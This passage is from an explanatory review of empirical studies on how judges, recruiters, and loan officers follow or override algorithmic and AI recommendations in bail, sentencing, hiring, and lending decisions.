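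Elections can provide better evidence because they change the consequences of a mistake for judges while the tool stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct changed little. Judges may have feared having to justify a release that the tool had advised against. But judges who became tougher before an election would also detain more high-risk defendants, with or without a tool.

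Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023. Several feared ending up in the news if they released someone who then hurt another person. One admitted to citing the risk score when a victim wanted the defendant locked up and the judge did not. Esthappan concludes that judges can use scores to shift accountability to the tool. They take a political risk if they release someone with a high score, but no comparable risk if they detain someone with a low one.

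Virginia introduced a risk tool for sex offenders that could only raise the recommended sentencing range, by allowing longer sentences for those with high scores, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, offer two hypotheses. A low score may have protected judges from political criticism, allowing them to be lenient where they had previously been afraid to be, or the tool may have led judges to see sex offenders in general as less dangerous.

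In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released more than half of the defendants recommended for detention, which they would almost never have done if fear of blame dominated their decisions. Some of these defendants had to post money first, which may have protected the judge from blame in another way. Fear of blame probably explains part of the recommendations' influence, but nobody has measured how much.

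### Why some tools changed little

Reformers often adopt risk tools explicitly to reduce incarceration, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) note in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, but a tool can influence many decisions without achieving this. Virginia began using risk scores for nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, hoping to divert a large share of low-risk offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

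Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the risk tool recommended for diversion. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for those with high scores, so total incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same. If the scores had helped judges decide whom to imprison, reoffending should have fallen even with the same number of people in prison, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

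Age explains part of this failure. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores. Judges had long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and they continued to do so. After the tool arrived, the chance of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. Young defendants' sentences lengthened by 12 percent relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53 percent in the simulation. By departing from the tool's recommendations, judges protected many young people from harsher sentences but left some high-risk offenders free.

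Whether those departures were mistakes depends on what sentencing is for. At a bail hearing in the mid-Atlantic city, the judge could lawfully consider only risk. A sentencing judge may also consider how much punishment a person deserves, which a tool that predicts only reoffending doesn't measure. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac describe judges' systematic departures as a sign that judges have other objectives. They had earlier argued that reluctance to jail young people probably affects bail decisions too, in which case some researchers had mistaken leniency for poor prediction. This may be true of some courts, but Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the tool within age groups as well.

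Stevenson and Doleac considered two other possible reasons why reoffending did not fall. The first was that prison made high-risk people more dangerous after release, which could have offset the benefit of locking them up. They found no sign of this, since incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The second was that the tool predicted poorly. Even a model they built under ideal conditions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended. That model could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but it is unclear how much of this the judges already knew.

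Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities across Virginia, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants relative to white defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where judges responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score. Judges' discretion, which reduced the tool's effect on young defendants, therefore added to its effect on Black defendants.

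In the mid-Atlantic city, however, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among defendants with the same likelihood of misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. But the drop in releases after an unrelated violent crime mainly affected non-white defendants.

Another possible reason for a small effect is that the tool is harsher than the judge, as it often was in Dane County. In the 2025 version of their study, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that when the two disagreed, the tool was usually the one recommending cash bail. Showing the judge the printout brought decisions closer to the recommendations but didn't change the share of decisions that turned out to be wrong. Following the tool in every case would have done worse than the judge, because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. They also tested a large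 language model, a system trained to produce text, as a substitute for the judge, and it did worse too.

This result may differ from the one in the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges did worse than their tool, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues allowed the tool to release as many defendants as the judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked people by risk. In Dane County, the researchers evaluated the recommendations as issued, including the threshold for cash bail. A tool might rank defendants better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations if its threshold is too strict. Dane County's hearings also involved a single judge over 30 months, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), and that judge may have been unusually good.

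The trial may also be a poor predictor of how the same judge would behave if she used the tool routinely. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which revisits the trial, argues that how much a judge responds to a tool can depend on the experiment's design. A judge who receives a printout in half of her cases may treat it differently than she would if she received one in every case.

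Judges can also lose interest in risk tools. Stevenson and Doleac found that the use of risk scores in Virginia appeared to decline over time, and took this as a sign that judges did not find them useful. In Kentucky, according to Esthappan's summary of Stevenson's 2018 evaluation, judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as the court administration's early support faded. Albright's data end in June 2013, two years after the reform, so her estimates measure the effect of a new recommendation backed by a legislature, but not how long that effect lasted.

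Neither state seriously penalized judges who departed from the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac argue that without a meaningful penalty, a risk tool is unlikely to be an effective way to carry out a reform. Kentucky's first two years suggest that this claim is too strong, since the recommendations changed many decisions even though judges could set them aside with two words. The later decline suggests that the effect may last only if someone keeps pressing judges to follow the recommendations.

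### Using the score as a reason

Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they reached on other grounds. In the courts Esthappan observed, judges opened most hearings by declaring that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. They cited a score when it supported their ruling, and otherwise said "despite the risk score" and gave a brief reason of their own, often a moral judgement about the charge.

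One judge described dismissing the high score of a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who had carried a gun with an extended magazine. The judge said the nature of the charge outweighed the score. In both cases, the judge relied on a view of the offence that the score did not reflect. These judges kept their authority, and the score gave them a respectable reason for their decision when it matched.

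The same judges sometimes depended on the tool much more. One told Esthappan that he normally tried to work out why a defendant had a high score before deciding whether to agree with it, but that when he was in a hurry he went straight to the number in the file. He was then like the overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. A judge can therefore have real authority over the first case of the morning and much less by the end of a crowded session.

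In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 percent of judges said that they always or often made decisions consistent with the tool's recommendations. That answer, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether judges deferred to the tool or agreed with it. A judge who follows the tool may also be partly following the court officer who entered the defendant's information. Earlier fieldwork that Esthappan reviews found officers adjusting this information so that the score would match their own view of the defendant.

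## Who decides whom to hire once software screens applicants?

Employers narrow the field of applicants in stages, and when software does some of the narrowing, it affects who is hired before the hiring manager makes any choice. The manager may never know that most of the applicants exist, whereas a bail judge receives a file on every defendant, including those the risk tool recommends detaining.

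### Where applicants drop out

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides recruiting into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. Sourcing means finding candidates by advertising the job or approaching people directly. Software can be used at each stage, but it doesn't always reject candidates before anyone has looked at them.

| Stage | What software may do | Can someone drop out before any person sees them? |
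|---|---|---|
| Job design | Draft the requirements, interview questions and scoring guide | Yes, if the requirements put them off applying |
| Sourcing | Suggest whom to approach | Yes, if they never hear about the job |
| Screening | Score or filter applications | Yes, if nobody reads the rejected ones |
| Interviewing | Ask the questions, transcribe and summarise the answers | Yes, if the software conducts the interview and nobody reviews it |
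| Offering | Rank the finalists | No, if a manager chooses among them |

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, describe hiring at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. Online applicants send contact details and some basic information. Software gives each an "engagement score", which rises with the amount of detail they provide, and those below a threshold go no further. The rest are eligible for an interview and then a language and analytical test. A recruiter then decides whether to make an offer. People who apply in person skip the engagement score.

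In Jabarian and Henkel's data, 6.7 percent of the 53,263 online applications dropped out before the interview stage, compared with 1.4 percent of the 17,621 made in person. The score probably explains much of that gap. But it accounts for only a small part of the total reduction in the applicant pool, since just 9 percent of the remaining applications led to an offer.

Other employers rely more on software at this stage. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that she could send the 15 percent of candidates an AI agent had approved to interview "almost blindly." Another used a generative AI tool for the first screening and saw no need to double-check whom it had filtered out. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure from Resume Builder that 21 percent of companies reject applicants without human review. The figure does not show how carefully people at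 the other companies review the rejections.

### Choosing from a list

Suppose 200 people apply for a job and software passes 20 of them to a manager. She interviews all 20 and hires the candidate the software ranked fourteenth. The firm's records show that she overrode the ranking, but she could not have hired any of the other 180 applicants because she did not know about them. If her own ranking of all 200 were unrelated to the software's, there would be only a one in ten chance that her first choice was among the 20.

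The more closely the two rankings agree, the less the manager loses, but she can't easily check this. The firm never observes how the 180 rejected applicants would have performed in the job, just as courts never observe what detained defendants would have done if released. An override rate based on her 20 candidates would also miss the software's largest effect, which is rejecting the other 180. She may have the formal right to reopen their files, but reading them at one minute each would take three hours.

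Even before AI, hiring managers chose from shortlists that human recruiters drew up. Software changes who or what decides which candidates appear on them. *Better Together* (2025) describes field experiments with real vacancies in which AI reports changed whom recruiters shortlisted, and therefore whom managers met. All the recruiters saw résumés and a résumé score, and some also saw a report from an interview conducted by AI. The recruiters with the report shortlisted candidates who had weaker résumé scores but stronger AI-assessed skills. Hiring managers, who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports, then interviewed the shortlisted candidates and decided who passed.

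### Managers who overrule a job test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied how managers use their freedom to hire whom they like when they can see every applicant's score. The 15 firms in the study hired for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. An outside company supplied an online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and job scenarios. Its algorithm rated about 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red, using the answers that had best predicted performance in the past. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but did not require them to follow it.

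Hoffman and colleagues measured the test's effect by comparing locations that adopted it at different times. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer. Turnover was a serious cost for these firms, because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

The researchers then asked whether managers improved on the test when they departed from it. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant with a worse colour while leaving out one with a better colour. Because a manager with few green applicants has less opportunity to pass them over, they used a rate:

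exception rate = pairs in which the manager hired the lower-rated applicant and left out the higher-rated one ÷ the largest possible number of such pairs.

For example, a manager has five green, three yellow and two red applicants for two jobs, and hires one green and one yellow. She has hired the yellow over four greens, which makes four pairs of a hired applicant and a better-rated one passed over. If she had hired both reds, each would have been hired over eight better-rated applicants, making 16 pairs, the most possible. Her exception rate is 4 ÷ 16, or 25 percent. The average in the study was 22 percent, so these managers did not always hire by colour. This figure is not comparable with the judges' override rate of 18 percent, which counts decisions instead of pairs.

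Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed in the job for about 6 percent less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools. The test also lengthened tenure less where managers made more exceptions, by about 9 percent at locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average, compared with about 25 percent at locations with an average rate.

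In the six firms with data on output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions raised it by any sizeable amount. There is therefore little sign that managers accepted shorter tenures to get more productive workers.

### Why an exception can still be right

In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a manager may make exceptions because she knows something the test missed, such as how well an applicant handled an interview, or because she is biased or mistaken. Managers who made more exceptions hired worse workers. If they had made exceptions only for the first reason, they should have hired better ones, so the result implies that bias or error plays a part. But the result describes managers' averages, and some individual exceptions may still have helped the firm. A manager who makes 30 exceptions, 10 good and 20 bad, could do worse overall than a colleague who makes five,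 even though her 10 good ones helped.

The data show hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may reflect offers that applicants declined. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one turned her down would seem to have ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held.

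The study's closest thing to a direct test of managers' exceptions compared passed-over applicants who were hired later with the people hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on much. The evidence against hiring reds first is stronger. Passed-over greens stayed about 14 percent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12 percent longer. These figures are averages, and they exclude applicants who were never hired.

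The firms did not randomly assign how much discretion managers had, so the study cannot show what would happen if they removed it. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limiting discretion could demoralise managers and would waste the knowledge of those who use it well. They also expect managers' judgement to be more valuable for complex jobs. A high exception rate is not always a sign of poor judgement. In Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges, it would not have distinguished the stronger judges from the weaker ones.

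### AI interviews and human decisions

In Jabarian and Henkel's field experiment at PSG, an AI voice agent conducted interviews that recruiters had previously done themselves. Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with the agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. A third group could choose. The agent used a language model to hold a spoken conversation and followed the same guide as the recruiters. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision.

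The AI took over asking the questions, choosing follow-ups and moving the conversation along. Recruiters still reviewed the recording, transcript and test results, rated the interview and decided whether to make an offer. The company had written the interview guide and gave everyone the same test.

Recruiters made offers to 9.73 percent of the applicants assigned to an AI interviewer and 8.70 percent of those assigned to a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month, so recruiters were not simply accepting weaker candidates. In a later version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of those hired. Most of the company's recruiters had expected AI interviews to be lower in quality.

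The AI influenced the recruiters' decisions through the information it collected. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of those conducted by people. Recruiters had the authority to discount what the AI collected, and to some extent they did. They gave its interviews slightly higher scores on average, but relied less on those scores when deciding and more on the language test.

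Part of the effect may have come from dividing the work rather than from the AI. Recruiters who conducted interviews also evaluated those applicants later, whereas with AI interviews they evaluated conversations they had not taken part in. A trial in which one person interviewed and another evaluated would help separate the two explanations. The division also added work for recruiters, who needed about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

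The AI interview could also lose applicants without anyone deciding to reject them. About 5 percent ended the conversation because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the interviews had technical problems. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best. He accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the experiment ended, but according to the paper, the company had no role in the analysis.

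### Following a biased recommendation

Employers often keep a person in the process to catch the software's mistakes, including racial bias. Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three candidates for an interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

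The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied or reversed the preferences they had measured in three real language models. For severe bias, they had the simulated AI recommend only the white candidates or only the non-white candidates.

For high-status jobs, participants who saw no AI recommendations favoured white candidates 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates. Assuming nobody reacted against the advice, the deference rate was about 81 percent in each case, compared with around 20 percent for the judges in Dane County and Kentucky. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants chose white candidates at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the rate at which the AI recommended them. Some participants followed the advice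 even though they rated it poor.

Everyone completed the round without recommendations first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later rounds. But neither would explain why choices moved so far in opposite directions depending on whom the AI favoured.

These percentages probably overstate how often recruiters at real firms would follow the AI. Wilson and colleagues made the four main candidates equal in quality, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. Recruiters usually see larger differences between applicants and may have to defend a shortlist to a manager. Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and had no stake in who got the job. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15 percent of the original trials, which suggests that many were not reading closely. The researchers excluded those trials.

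The researchers set the time limit to match the pace at which recruiters read résumés, and they found no sign that hiring experience made participants less susceptible. The result is therefore good evidence that a hurried reviewer can pass on a system's bias when candidates are hard to tell apart. Hoffman and colleagues' study, in which managers regularly hired against the test, is better evidence of how often hiring staff resist a score when they can see all the applicants.

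### Who defines a good candidate?

Someone has to decide what screening software should look for, and that choice may matter more than any later override. The job test at the 15 firms rated applicants by how well their answers matched those of people who went on to perform well. PSG judged its hires by whether they started work and stayed a month. A manager who cared more about patience or initiative would have had to persuade the people building the system to measure it.

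*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) reports a two-year study of developers building a machine-learning hiring system for a large international organization. The developers wanted to learn from data which candidates to choose, without depending on hiring experts' opinions. They found that the system also had to be relevant to its users, and they went back and forth between excluding and including the experts' knowledge. Developers and experts eventually settled on a practice that combined machine learning with that knowledge. The experts lost exclusive control over how the organization judged candidates, but the developers did not gain it. Recruiters may have less room for this kind of negotiation when an outside vendor supplies the software.

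With generative AI, a recruiter can set new criteria for every vacancy, often without a developer. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. One described recording a conversation with the hiring manager and having Google's Gemini extract the themes, which his team turned into interview questions and scoring guides. He said they did not have to do "too much beyond that". Another passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said people rarely went back to the transcripts. Yet the recruiters generally insisted that they were in control, and the one who used Gemini said his team did not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring".

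Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and the evidence before recruiters make what they recognise as a decision. A recruiter who carefully edits a draft scoring guide still decides what it rewards, however. The interviews show how AI can have this influence, but not how often it changes who gets a job. The researchers contacted 560 people, interviewed only recruiters who had used generative AI, and relied on what those recruiters said about their own work.

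Some recruiters were also relying more on "gut instinct" and on whether a person seemed to fit the company's culture. Applicants now use AI to match their résumés to job descriptions, and several recruiters had come to distrust applications that looked too perfect. Relying on instinct gives recruiters more influence over the candidates who remain at the end of the process, and it may bring back the personal bias that some of them hoped AI would remove.

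Larger field studies from 2026 have not settled how much recruiters defer to software. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes Kaya and Bogers's study of a recommendation system that recruiters used at the Danish job site Jobindex. The study covers 41,390 jobs over 17 months and reports how widely recruiters adopted the system, how they engaged with it and how well it did its task. None of these measures shows whom the recruiters would have chosen without the system.

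The same review describes Galdón-Clavell's audit of a public employment service that matched people to vacancies in seven partly automated stages. The audit used about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Overall results looked equal across groups, but there were disparities by salary and age, and among people who belonged to more than one group. Even with that many records, the audit could not separate the effects of the vendor, the staff, the data and the process design, so it could not establish whose choices produced the disparities.

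## Who decides on a loan once a model scores the borrower?

Lending is one of the best places to study who decides, because lenders can record the model's recommendation, the officer's decision and every later repayment. Repayments also show how much money the lender made or lost on each loan. But nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and studies of bail and hiring have the same kind of gap.

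A loan officer who accepts a model's recommendation to approve a loan can still depart from the model by lending more, charging less interest or allowing more time to repay. An override rate that counts only approvals and refusals would miss these changes.

### A lender that brought loan officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small business owners. From 2016 to 2020, loan officers made its lending decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system handled every application without human intervention. Since then, officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation.

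The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24 percent, so the AI could no longer offset high risk with a high enough rate. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more. Neither reason implies that the AI had done its original job badly. Chen and colleagues do not compare profits before and after the change, so their study can't show whether the return to human decisions raised profits.

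The AI, which the company built in-house, draws on more than 20,000 variables, including credit records and consumption data. It recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer decides every application, whereas some other lenders let software decide the clear cases and send officers only those in between. The company assigns each application to an officer at random. The officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who helped prepare the application, and must then give written reasons for the decision.

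Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended refusing 61 percent of them. If the AI had still decided alone and made the same judgments, it would have refused those borrowers.

This 61 percent is a share of approved loans, not of all applications. Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping information about rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate how often officers overrode the AI overall. The officers approved about 11,300 loans against its advice. That would be 75 percent of the AI's recommended refusals if there were 15,000 of them, but only 11 percent if there were 100,000.

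Officers also changed the terms of the loans. They approved an average credit line of about 162,000 yuan, compared with the AI's 127,000. Their average interest rate was 14.5 percent instead of 18.2, and their average term was 25 months instead of 17. According to the company, they rarely refused an applicant the AI had approved. Their disagreements with the AI therefore mostly favoured the borrower.

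These officers had real authority over the loans they approved. Unlike the hurried loan officer in the opening example, they had time to question applicants and could get information the model lacked.

### Did the officers' changes make money?

To find out, Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI:

value added by the officer = (actual profit − estimated profit under the AI's recommendation) ÷ amount borrowed.

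In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The borrower took 100,000 yuan, half the limit, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume he would also have borrowed half of the AI's smaller limit, or 50,000 yuan, which would have earned the company 3,491 yuan. The officer's decision therefore added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44 percent of the amount borrowed, because the larger loan more than made up for the lower rate.

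Across all the loans, officers added an average of 0.21 percent in value. The median was 0.18 percent, and officers added value in 57 percent of cases, according to the researchers' May 2026 presentation of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. The standard deviation was about 6 percentage points, so the small average combines many larger gains and losses.

The officers' average gain over the AI depends on how the researchers estimate the AI's profit. For loans the AI would have refused, they assume the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate. This assumption lowers the AI's average rate from the 18.2 percent it recommended to 16.4 percent. Using the recommended rates throughout would raise the AI's estimated profit and shrink the officers' average gain. That gain is already small, so it is weak evidence that officers do better than the AI overall.

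In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objects to another assumption, that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under the AI's terms. Suppose an officer lends twice what the AI would have, and the borrower can't keep up with the payments. The estimate assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it understates the harm the officer did. It also leaves out the benefit of the AI refusing a risky borrower, because it applies that borrower's repayment record to the money the AI would have lent elsewhere.

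Chen and colleagues found similar patterns when they excluded loans with payments more than ten days late. Very few borrowers in the full sample failed to repay the principal, partly because the company pursues debts aggressively, so this problem may be small here. The estimate may also overstate how well the AI would have done because it assumes that borrowers would have accepted the AI's higher rates and smaller limits, when some might have gone to a competitor.

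### When the officers helped

The records are more useful for showing which kinds of decisions went well. In the table, a positive number means officers added more value on loans with that feature than on other loans. The figures are percentage points of the amount borrowed. Each comes from a separate comparison that accounts for the month, the borrower's industry and the officer.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in value added |
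|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Comment discussed business prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Comment mentioned family support | 13% | +0.46 |
| Comment explained a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Customer officer worked in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
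| Officer had fallen behind the usual pace of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval came during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Approval came just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.39 |

The first five features indicate soft information. One officer wrote that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help with repayments. Another explained that a rise in debt came from a home renovation that was now finished. A model's data may include the debt but not the reason for it. This is the best evidence in the study for keeping human discretion, because it shows what people contributed as well as whether they made more money.

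Liu argues, however, that the link between soft information and profit may partly reflect which applicants the officers approved, rather than better use of the information. Officers may approve applicants whom the AI rejected mainly when they learn something favourable about them, and the data don't include the comparable applicants they refused. Liu suggests repeating the analysis on loans that both the AI and the officer approved, where they can disagree only about the terms.

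The next three features involve incentives. Officers may have been too lenient with people from their home province. They were also supposed to visit the customer officers who prepared applications, but long journeys to remote areas probably weakened that supervision. The company deliberately added to the pressure to approve loans by displaying officers' progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Managers therefore influenced individual decisions even though officers had the final say.

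The last four features are meant to capture distrust of the AI and fatigue, but some of them are poor measures. Having other loans describes the borrower, not the officer, and may mark cases where the AI has an advantage whatever the officer thinks of it. An officer who rereads a bank statement may distrust the software or may have noticed something worrying. At least one officer did distrust the AI, telling the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model". The researchers also suggest that some officers may have changed recommendations to show that the company still needed them.

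None of these comparisons explains much of the variation in results. Even the model with the strongest feature, loans from other lenders, explains only about 2.4 percent. The comparisons show when officers tended to do better, but they would be little use for predicting whether a particular override will turn out well.

### Changing how officers are paid

Until July 2024, the company paid loan officers a fixed salary and a bonus, and did not explicitly consider loan quality when evaluating them. It then began giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months.

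Officers seemed to make better use of soft information after the change. The gain associated with family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 percentage points. The loss associated with a shared home province fell from 1.57 to 0.31 percentage points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Caring more about defaults may have made officers less willing to do favours.

The loss associated with falling behind the usual pace of approvals rose from 0.60 to 0.94 points. Busy hours had made no difference before, but now came with a loss of 0.60 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who worried more about loan quality found the work more tiring and relied less on the AI.

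The pay rule may not be the only cause, because the company split its loan department from the department that solicits applications at roughly the same time, and no comparable group of officers kept the old rule. Still, the results suggest that the value of an officer's discretion depends on how the company rewards him, even when the model and his right to overrule it stay the same.

### Replacing people and adding people

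The strongest case for removing human discretion comes from American car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment at a large auto lender in which full automation produced 10.2 percent higher profits and 6.8 percent lower default rates than human underwriters, who assess applications and set loan terms.

The lender randomly assigned each application to either the automated system or a person. According to a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues, the experiment covered about 2 million applications and led to about 140,000 loans. Profit was 26.4 percent on the loans people made and 2.7 percentage points higher on the automated system's loans, which also had a default rate 1.6 points lower. These figures cover only the loans made, not the total profit from all the applications each received. The system and the people performed similarly on simple,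 low-risk loans, and the system's advantage came from riskier and more complex ones.

Incentives explain part of the difference. Car dealers can send one customer's application to several lenders, so an underwriter must offer attractive terms to win the business. This lender had stricter rules for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125 percent of the car's value, but just below that threshold an underwriter could still offer a risky borrower a competitive rate. Human underwriters approved riskier borrowers there and charged them less. After three years, the default rate on loans in this range was 8 percentage points lower for those underwritten by the machine than for those underwritten by humans.

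*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) found that more human discretion could help. It studied 428 companies that offer trade credit, which lets business customers receive goods and pay later. These suppliers used an outside platform whose model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, received a slider that let them raise or lower the limit using their own expertise and private information. The others could also depart from the recommendation, but had less scope to do it.

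Suppliers with the slider moved further from the model's recommendations, and their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers. But the improvement in credit risk came only from very opaque private firms, which had no public financial statements or social media accounts. For customers that several suppliers were competing for, the slider led to worse credit risk but more future sales. A supplier may reasonably accept more credit risk in return for more sales. The researchers caution that the experiment was too short to show long-run effects. Costello serves on the platform's advisory board.

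The two experiments are compatible because they tested different arrangements. Jansen and colleagues compared a person with a machine, while Costello and colleagues gave people who already had a machine's recommendation more freedom to change it. Suppose an underwriter working alone would make 20 mistakes in 100 cases, and a model would make 15. If the underwriter sees the model's recommendations, corrects four of its mistakes and introduces two new ones, the total falls to 13, fewer than either would make alone.

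To improve on the model's decision, a person needs information the model lacks. A supplier may know a customer from years of trading, and the Chinese loan officers spoke to each applicant for half an hour. A car-loan underwriter probably has less to add, because he usually works from an application that a dealer has sent electronically. The machine also did better on the complex car loans, which included people with thin credit files, so a lack of data about the borrower isn't enough by itself to make human judgement valuable.

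### When the past is a poor guide

Many lenders still employ underwriters even though automated underwriting can perform well. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, offers one explanation based on American car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lenders automated many more decisions for applicants whose credit scores were above a cutoff. Khoei compared loans just above and just below these cutoffs, before and after the pandemic began.

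Before the pandemic, loans approved by automated systems and by people defaulted at similar rates. Afterwards, the loans approved automatically defaulted more often. The comparison covers borrowers with fairly high credit scores, for whom Jansen and colleagues had also found little difference in normal times. A separate comparison between lenders suggests that full automation did the most damage among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores.

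Human underwriters responded to the crisis by approving smaller, shorter loans and lending less relative to the car's value. Khoei argues that they could anticipate layoffs in affected industries and discount credit scores that pandemic relief had inflated, while models trained on earlier data could not adapt in time. Lenders also raised interest rates on automated loans, and the higher rates may themselves have caused some of the extra defaults.

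This gives lenders a reason to keep human underwriters even where their judgement adds nothing in an ordinary year. But they have to keep enough of them to handle a crisis. During the pandemic, lenders that used both models and human underwriters sent only modestly more applications to people, because their underwriters were already busy and hiring others took time.

### Helping officers disagree well

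Lenders that leave the decision to loan officers need those officers to know which of the model's recommendations to override. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment that varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes the experiment in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Evaluators who saw the factors could question the algorithm's reasoning as well as its conclusion.

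Showing evaluators the factors hardly increased how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their overrides more selective and effective. They were better at noticing when the factors seemed inconsistent, and could correct the algorithm in those cases. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the benefit came from a small number of decisions, and too much disagreement made results worse. Lu reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals.

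The Chinese officers corrected the model mostly with facts from outside it, whereas Lu's evaluators could also find mistakes by examining the model's reasons. Those mistakes are much harder to find when a lender shows officers only a score and a recommendation. The lender in the SCHUFA case could not have shown its staff the model's reasons, because it did not know the weights.

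## Do clinicians and insurers treat algorithmic advice the same way?

In American health care, a clinician decides what care a patient needs, and an insurer often decides whether to pay for it. Both now get advice from software. Clinicians usually meet the patient and are responsible for the result, while insurance staff mostly work from a file, for a company that pays less when care ends sooner.

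### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug in a hospital's electronic system, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs and known allergies. If it finds a conflict, it displays an alert. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert.

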